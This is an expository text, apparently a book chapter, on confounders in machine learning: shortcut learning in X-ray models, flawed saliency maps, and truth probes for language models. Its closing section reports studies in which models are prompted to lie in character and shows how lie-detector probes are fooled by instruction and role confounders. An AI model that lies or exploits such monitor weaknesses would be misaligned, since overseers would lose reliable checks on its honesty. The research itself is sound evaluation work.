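Suppose someone ignores the images and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. The AUC of this rule is the share of pairs, each with one patient with pneumonia and one without, that it ranks correctly. Ties count half, so guessing would give 0.5. In the pooled test set, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others come from NIH. The rule therefore ranks about 74% of the pairs correctly (0.92 × 0.80), and another 25% are ties because both patients come from the same hospital. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, in line with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues calculated.

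They then trained networks on each hospital's data and on both together, and tested them on X-rays of new patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within either hospital, the network trained on both performed hardly any differently from one trained there alone. The gain in the pooled AUC came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. For the pooled AUC to reach 0.931 with such ordinary results inside each hospital, the network must have correctly ranked nearly every pair made up of a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and a patient without pneumonia from NIH.

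External validation means testing a model on data from a source that played no part in its training. In Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, so a buyer who relied on the 0.931 from the internal test would expect too much of it. It still did better there than the other two networks, although only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Pooling made the internal test a bad guide to how good the network was, but didn't clearly make the network worse.

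### Changing only the disease rates

The three hospitals differ in many ways, so the researchers ran an experiment that varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
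| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates diverged, it did better at those hospitals but no better in Indiana. Its Indiana results even fell, but the fall is less certain than the improvement because Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the confidence intervals overlap.

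A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal letters were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have removed the shortcut.

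The researchers also inspected the network's embeddings, the short lists of numbers it condenses each image into before giving an answer. The hospital accounted for more of the variation in them than pneumonia did. Embeddings and hospital-recognition tests show what information a network has available, but not whether its pneumonia predictions depend on that information. The experiment with the disease rates matters because it tests that dependence.

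### The same problem inside one hospital

Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

The network succeeded because of differences in equipment. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners, and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with a different style of text. The researchers noticed this only when they later went through the images by hand. A person familiar with chest X-rays can easily read an inverted one, but inverting an image greatly changes the numbers the network receives.

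Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung already show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at hospitals all over the world and still miss an untreated patient who has just arrived in an emergency department. As in the asthma example, treatment confounds the prediction, but here the treatment is visible in the image.

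### COVID-19: every case from another source

In 2020, several research groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The disease was new, so few X-rays of patients with it existed, and researchers collected them from whatever sources they could find. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of dataset to find out what networks learn from it.

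Their 408 images with COVID-19 came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and pictures from websites. The images without it were the same 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech's group had used, which date from 1992 to 2015, before the disease existed. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. In an account of the work by the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, Joseph Janizek explains that this "worst-case confounding" allows a network to recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease.

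The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be a better training set, because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on new X-rays from that dataset and badly on the American data. The Spanish images without COVID-19 came from one hospital and those with it from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

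DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler models had the same drop, so excessive flexibility didn't explain it. The drop might also have occurred because COVID-19 was labeled differently in the two sources. X-rays in journals usually show signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

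### Three ways to find the shortcut

The external test suggested that the networks used shortcuts, without identifying them. For that the researchers first made saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. Each pixel gets a score, and the software colours the picture accordingly. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the image x with reference images x′, here X-rays without COVID-19. It fades gradually from a reference image to x and records how sensitive the network's output f is to each pixel along the way:

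φ(i) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The average covers many reference images and many points along each fade. For a linear model, this gives the same scores as the Shapley formula did for Laura's students.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but also frequently highlighted the letters marking left and right. Other bright spots were the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, the diaphragm, and arrows drawn on figures in journal articles. Radiologists don't normally look at these places for signs of COVID-19.

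The second tool was a pair of image-generating networks. One learned to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look as if it came from the COVID-19 collection, and the other learned the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which forced the alterations to be convincing. Converting an image and then reversing the change had to return roughly the original, so the generators couldn't replace one patient with another. The generators made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, which makes medical sense. They also added and removed letters and changed the brightness of the borders.

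These generated images show how the two collections differ, but a given classifier may not use those differences. So the researchers ran their classifiers on the altered images, and their predictions reliably changed. The alterations therefore included most of what the classifiers relied on, but because lungs, letters and borders all changed at once, the test couldn't show how much each contributed.

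To test how the letters on the X-rays affected the model's predictions, the researchers swapped them between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the patient without the disease, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the patient with it. To check whether other edits would have the same effect, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the score of the patient with COVID-19 as much as the letter swap did, and only four raised the other patient's score as much.

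They also tested the shoulders, which tended to sit at the top of the picture in the COVID-19 collection and slightly lower in the other. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, more than almost all of the random patches did. Both experiments show that a change unrelated to the lungs can overturn a diagnosis. But the published figures for each experiment come from one or two X-rays, so they don't show how large the effect is on average.

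### What external validation misses

A model can pass an external test by using a shortcut that is also present in the new data. If COVID-19 is more common among men than women in both the original and the new data, a network that infers a patient's sex from the chest X-ray gains accuracy on both. The Allen School account gives a similar example from Alex DeGrave, in which a network detects that a patient is elderly and raises the predicted risk because the disease is more common in old people. The prediction isn't wrong in itself, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age would count it twice if she treated the result as independent evidence from the lungs.

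DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) as well at new hospitals as at the original one. Staff often choose the direction according to how ill a patient is, because someone who can't stand up usually gets a front-to-back image in bed. The difference in the patients' position appeared in both the American and the Spanish data.

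They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. Half of the performance disappeared in Valencia, and some of the rest might come from shortcuts that also worked there. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts, so the external test supports only the claim that roughly half of the performance depended on the original sources.

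These models probably harmed few patients. According to the Allen School account, DeGrave thinks clinical use was rare or non-existent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it isn't clear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

### A shortcut nobody is looking for

DeGrave's group knew before it started that the dataset was badly built. It is harder to find a confounder that nobody suspects.

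In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patients avoided refried beans or beer. The task was deliberately silly, since knees don't reveal what people eat, but the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers traced this success to several confounding variables in the images. For instance, a clinic might have its own scanner and its own mix of patients with their own eating habits.

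When a model predicts from knee X-rays whether patients drink beer, with an AUC of 0.73, readers look for a mistake. If it had predicted early signs of a joint disease equally well, a journal could have published the result with a saliency map, and readers would probably have found a medical reason for some part of the knee it highlighted.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial signals to training images so that some networks demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether a person who hadn't been told about the signal could discover it from the explanations. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight on a map. Attribution methods also raised false alarms, indicating that a network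 relied on the planted signal when it didn't.

The false alarms are the more damaging result, because a map that highlights a metal letter whether or not the network uses it gives no evidence either way.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* examines this directly. Its background is a well-known success story from 2019, in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The model was supposed to tell horses from cars, and the watermark was much more common on the horse pictures. Nobody had checked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the model didn't use it, but many people took the result as proof that such maps reveal what a model has learned.

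Clark, Oliveira and colleagues used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained networks under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each and said nothing about the animal. In the third there were no watermarks at all. They then tested every network on new pictures from all three conditions, with these AUCs:

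| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first network had learned the shortcut, since its AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark stopped being informative. The second network's AUC barely changed.

The attributions hardly distinguished the two. The researchers made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average score of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever network they were explaining. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark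 had been informative in training accounted for only 2% or 3% when they compared the first two networks.

A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps, and so did the brightness of the pixels. To separate edges from brightness, the researchers inverted the encoding so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were as accurate as before, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less than its share of the importance in all three conditions, and a third did so in two.

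The formula for saliency maps may explain why. It multiplies the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between the pixel and a reference. Analysts often use an all-zero picture as the reference, which is black under the usual encoding and white under the inverted one. A white watermark is therefore far from the reference in the first case and close to it in the second, although nothing about the cats or dogs has changed.

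A second experiment altered the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In one condition, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on these had an AUC of 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 when lightness no longer indicated the category. For four of the five methods, the share of credit given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. The fifth, an older method called Deconvolution, responded to unusual lightness only in networks that had learned to use it, but it had no such advantage in the watermark experiment.

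Some of the highlighted watermarks may not have been false alarms. The networks with no watermarks in training gave watermarks the highest scores, and their AUC also fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test pictures had one. Watermarks were new to these networks and did affect their output, so the high scores could be faithful. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark, to subtract it from the image of the animal beneath, as the diabetes model used breakfast. But the experiment does show that a highlighted object is not enough to infer a shortcut, though this inference is common.

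The researchers also ignored whether the scores were positive or negative. A map that showed this might reveal the watermark pushing the first network towards "dog" and the second in no consistent direction. They used only one type of network and the default settings of each method. The watermark was also conspicuous, so subtler signals could give different results.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

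Experiments like these leave open the hope that a better attribution method will solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't guarantee a solution. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose general form is the formula that DeGrave's group used. Its members have two properties:

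- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference data.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own curve.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model reacts when someone slightly changes one feature of one case, and has only the attribution for that case. The user's sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "yes" when the model does react, and the specificity is the chance of correctly answering "no" when it doesn't, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

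specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so it already reaches this limit. Relying on the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to work better than flipping the coin.

A small example shows the reason. Let the only feature be the brightness of a metal letter on a scale from 0 to 10, with reference images spread evenly over the scale. The X-ray in question has a brightness of 5. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score as the output minus the average output. Consider three models:

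- The first always outputs 0. The letter's score is 0.
- The second outputs the brightness minus 5. The average output is 0 and so is the output for this X-ray, so the score is again 0.
- The third outputs 0 up to a brightness of 6, and above that it outputs the brightness minus 6. The average output is 0.8, so the score is −0.8.

If someone makes the letter slightly brighter or darker, only the second model's output changes, but its score is the same as that of the model that ignores the letter. Small changes from this brightness don't affect the third model's output, yet its score isn't zero, because it behaves differently on other X-rays. The proof generalises this construction by showing that for any behaviour near the case and any score, there is a model with both.

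The theorem depends on two assumptions. Some reference data must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is almost always true. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and for them the scores do identify the coefficients. If the changes are small enough, the theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity at the case itself and ignores reference data.

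This seems to contradict DeGrave's group, which chose its method partly because it is guaranteed to credit important pixels and give no credit to unimportant ones. The guarantee of no credit applies to pixels that the network never uses on any image, but not to pixels that it ignores on this image and uses on others, like the letter in the third model. A feature can also matter a great deal and still score zero when its effects over the reference images cancel out, as in the second model.

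The theorem concerns worst-case models, which real training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a family of simple one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they prove that under mild conditions the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the model's true slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained real networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at detecting which features the networks reacted to. Simpler methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method they tried was about as accurate as random guessing.

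In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, changed by up to 10% of its range. A single pixel rarely matters much to a network, so this task may be harder than noticing that a whole metal letter is bright. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but it still applies to a user who looks at one case. It doesn't cover what someone could learn from maps of thousands of X-rays with the letter in different places.

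### Why the COVID-19 maps were useful

DeGrave's group did find real shortcuts with the kind of maps that these later studies criticise. One reason is that the researchers already had strong evidence of a shortcut, so they needed the maps only to suggest candidates. They had reason to suspect a shortcut because of where the data came from, and the drop in Valencia was a sign that something was wrong.

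The shortcuts were also easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant. A metal letter has sharp edges and a bright surface, so for the reasons given in *Feature salience*, a map might have highlighted it even if the network ignored it. Anyone with medical training knows that the letter isn't a sign of pneumonia. If a network had used the patient's sex or age, its map might have highlighted the ribs and lungs, which would have looked reassuring. The hospital could be identified from most regions of the NIH images, and a map that highlights most of an image isn't useful.

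Examining many X-rays also helped. Janizek says in the Allen School account that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of images, and that the problems only become clear after looking at many. A typical paper shows three or four, chosen by its authors.

Most importantly, the researchers tested the network directly by swapping the letters, and the 1,000 random patches showed that the effect was specific to the letters. The maps highlighted the letters, but that alone wouldn't have shown that the network used them. Bilodeau and colleagues generally recommend this approach of changing a feature many times, running the model each time, and looking at the outputs.

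In the recent example with cats and dogs, the maps barely distinguished the network that had learned the shortcut from the one that hadn't. Testing the same two networks on pictures with a different arrangement of watermarks distinguished them much more clearly, as one network's AUC fell by 0.13 and the other's stayed almost the same.

Editing an X-ray can make it unlike any image the network was trained on, and the output may then change merely because the image is unfamiliar, as probably happened to the networks trained without watermarks. Random patches partly control for this effect. A larger problem is that someone has to think of the edit. A person can cut out a letter, but it isn't obvious how to remove a scanner's traces from every pixel without changing how the patient's lungs appear. Generated images can help because the generator finds the differences automatically, but a person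 still has to decide which of its changes are medical.

### Training a network to ignore the shortcut

Researchers can try to remove a shortcut during training if they know what it is and have a record of it for each image. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), from the same group at the University of Washington, uses adversarial training to do this for the direction of the X-ray beam. A second network is trained to predict the direction from what the pneumonia network computes. Training penalises the pneumonia network whenever that prediction is correct, so it learns to predict pneumonia without revealing the direction. The resulting model did better at outside hospitals than both an ordinary network and earlier methods for handling confounders.

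This only deals with the shortcut that the researchers named. It also requires both sick and healthy patients among those X-rayed with the beam in each direction. In the original COVID-19 data, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so removing all information about the source from a network's output would also remove all information about the disease. DeGrave's group therefore recommends collecting and processing images the way the future clinic will, with sick and healthy patients from the same places. It also suggests predicting how severe a radiologist would judge the visible signs of COVID-19 to be, rather than whether the patient has it. Radiologists can give a severity score to an X-ray taken in 2010 or cut from a journal, but the scores don't make up for the lack of COVID-19 patients in the NIH data.

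## Language models: truth probes trained on confounded statements

The chest X-ray networks learned shortcuts from their training data. Data can also cause problems later, when a researcher gathers examples to explain a trained model. Most of the earlier explanations described the model correctly and misled only about the world. A confounder in the researcher's examples can make the explanation wrong about the model itself, however well the model was trained.

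A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. For a truth probe, they run statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model one at a time. They save the activations of the last token at one layer, because only the last token can carry information from the whole statement. They then fit the formula

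chance that the statement is true = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations minus its average, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The language model itself doesn't change.

If the probe classifies new statements with high accuracy, people usually conclude that the model represents which statements are true. That would be useful because language models sometimes output falsehoods that contradict information they have stored, and a probe might detect these falsehoods.

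### A probe that responds to "not"

Suppose a researcher collects 50 true and 50 false statements. An easy way to write a false statement is to insert "not" into a true one, so 40 of the false statements are negated, compared with 10 of the true ones. A probe that detects only negation labels the negated statements false and the rest true. It classifies 40 of the true statements and 40 of the false ones correctly, for an accuracy of 80%.

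The probe scores about 80% again on statements held back from the same list, because they have the same imbalance. It also scores about 80% on a new topic if the researcher wrote those statements in the same way. On a balanced set, where half of the true statements and half of the false ones are negated, the probe scores 50%. If 40 of the true statements and 10 of the false ones are negated, it scores 20%.

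In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe on LLaMA 30b, an earlier Meta model, using the original lists of statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. Probes trained on the other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

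These probes are very unlikely to have learned to detect "not", because their training lists contained few negated statements. They must have learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. This may be how well the words fit together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together equally well in the true statement "The Earth orbits the sun" and in its false negation.

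Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concede that more negated examples would probably help, but they list other properties that would be harder to separate from truth, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are also commonly believed, but the probe would be most useful for statements whose truth nobody knows yet.

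### Searching without labels

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to avoid this problem by using no labels. For each question it makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The method relies on the hope that few properties of a text other than its truth fit this pattern.

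*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and the reverse for the others. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the paper also tests this.

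The researchers used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to test whether the methods could identify positive reviews. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler methods did well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. The simpler methods now sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values. Some of these probes sorted the prompts by the added word perfectly.

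Real data rarely contain a randomly inserted word like "banana", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third experiment involved classifying texts by topic, and its prompt described Alice's general position without giving her opinion of each text. On the texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion.

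The activations still reflected the sentiment of the reviews. Plots showed two large groups corresponding to Alice's opinions, each divided less clearly into positive and negative reviews. The methods found the most prominent feature, which depends on the model as well as the text. An instruction-tuned version of another model gave an equally clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

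Levinstein and Herrmann had found the same weakness with negation. Their CCS probes met the training goal almost perfectly but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones. Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average to remove such clues, but these probes still separated plain and negated statements.

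### Separating truth from polarity

Better data can remove a known confounder. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and trained on equal numbers of both. They describe the activations as

a = μ + τG + τpP

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. G is a general truth direction. P is a direction that separates true from false in plain statements and does the reverse in negated ones.

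If every training statement is plain, p is always 1 and the formula reduces to μ + τ(G + P). No amount of such data can separate G from P. Suppose the probe simply uses the direction G + P, and that G and P are at right angles. A statement's score is then

τ(|G|² + p|P|²)

Plain statements always come out in the right order. Negated statements come out in the right order if G is longer than P and in reverse order if P is longer, and they are not separated if the two are equally long.

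*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports all three situations in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and G about 10%. By the formula, a plain statement then scores 0.48τ and a negated one −0.28τ, so false negated statements score higher than true ones. As predicted, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on plain statements between layers 4 and 10 but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. A probe from an early layer can therefore look accurate while measuring something other than truth in general. At layer 12 each direction explained about 33%, and in the middle layers G explained more than P.

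Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier on the balanced statements at layer 12, where they had found the widest separation between true and false statements. It was correct for 94% of statements on topics left out of training, and it also worked on German translations. They then gave the language model role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent with or without a reason to hide termites. The classifier separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly honest replies with 94% accuracy. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced statements was 79% accurate, so balancing the training data was not enough by itself to reach 94%.

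Balancing the data rules out only the properties that researchers chose to balance, but testing on new topics can reveal others. When Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Something specific to cities also correlated with truth, and testing on cities alone would not have revealed this.

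Truth probes have more trouble with new formats. Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. They also tried statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these five-city lists had an AUC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUC of only 0.57 on them. The five-city lists therefore contained usable information that the two-city probe missed. The difficulty of counting may explain this, but longer lists also make longer sentences, so sentence length is another possible confounder.

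### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements about cities, and that many weights can fit almost any set of labels for so few statements. Testing on new statements usually reveals memorisation, but it may not when they reuse words from the training statements.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

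On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could memorise much more, judging by its higher control score.

High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says it also indicates that the model "genuinely encodes the target property", which doesn't follow if the data are confounded. If each of the 100 statements in the example is given a random label, no probe can predict the random labels of new statements, so the control accuracy is about 50%. The probe that responds only to "not" then has a selectivity of 30 points.

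A better control keeps the suspected confounder by shuffling the labels separately within the 50 plain statements and the 50 negated ones. Four fifths of the negated statements are still labeled false, so a control probe can score 80% from negation alone, and the original probe's selectivity drops to zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. For the controls, the researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This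 rules out position as the whole explanation, but not other confounders that vary among states at the same position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels. Because these labels depend on the word, they are easy to recover from activations that identify the word, so low selectivity may partly reflect the activations.

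### Probes on random networks

Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

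The paper proposes a formal version of this check. Train the probe on the real model, then on B copies of the model with random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes for the sentiment of film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable.

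Random networks do so well because they still give different words different activations. A probe can learn from its labels that "wonderful" goes with good reviews, even if the network has learned nothing about reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment during training. Failing the test doesn't prove that BERT ignores sentiment, though, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers.

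This check would probably expose the probe that responds to "not", since a random network also passes that word on. It wouldn't expose a probe that responds to whether a statement is commonly believed, because a random network has no information about people's beliefs. That probe would fail on the random network and succeed on the trained one, even though it isn't detecting truth.

The experiments with BERT also provide little evidence about the largest current models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the approach extends to them, because researchers can use substitutes that need less compute than a fully random network, such as randomising one block of layers.

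### Changing the activations

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them to buy shares.

To test whether a model uses the truth direction, researchers can change its activations while it runs. They can add a multiple of the direction and see whether the model starts to accept false statements, or remove the direction and see whether the model can no longer tell true from false. Removal replaces each activation vector h with h − (w · h)w, where w is the truth direction scaled to length 1. If the output changes, the direction has an effect on it. Bürger and colleagues left this test to future work,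 so their results show that the activations contain information about truth, but not that this information affects what the model writes.

If removing the direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still have used it. The model may also store the same information in a second place, where a new probe would find it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether a model needs the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that other parts of a network can compensate for a removed part, and that some interventions produce an effect by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

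An intervention can also succeed when the direction is confounded. If a direction tracks obedience to instructions, pushing a model along it might turn wrong answers into right ones because users usually want right answers. The experiment would show that the direction affects the model's answers, but not that it represents truth. Even a well-understood direction describes only the model, so *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends using such findings to form hypotheses about the world that researchers then test independently.

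### Lie detectors on newer models

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of confounded probes. The researchers evaluated eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered simple questions twice, correctly as a helpful assistant and falsely in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. Some people would call this acting, but it could still mislead a user.

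Most of the earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed the ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction alone. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the same character instruction and tested the probes again.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicted with a suspected confounder. In one, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made the false answer the more likely continuation. In another, the model played a character who privately held a false belief. In the third, the confounder was obedience to instructions. The instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]". The table gives some of the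 AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
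| Plain and negated statements, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
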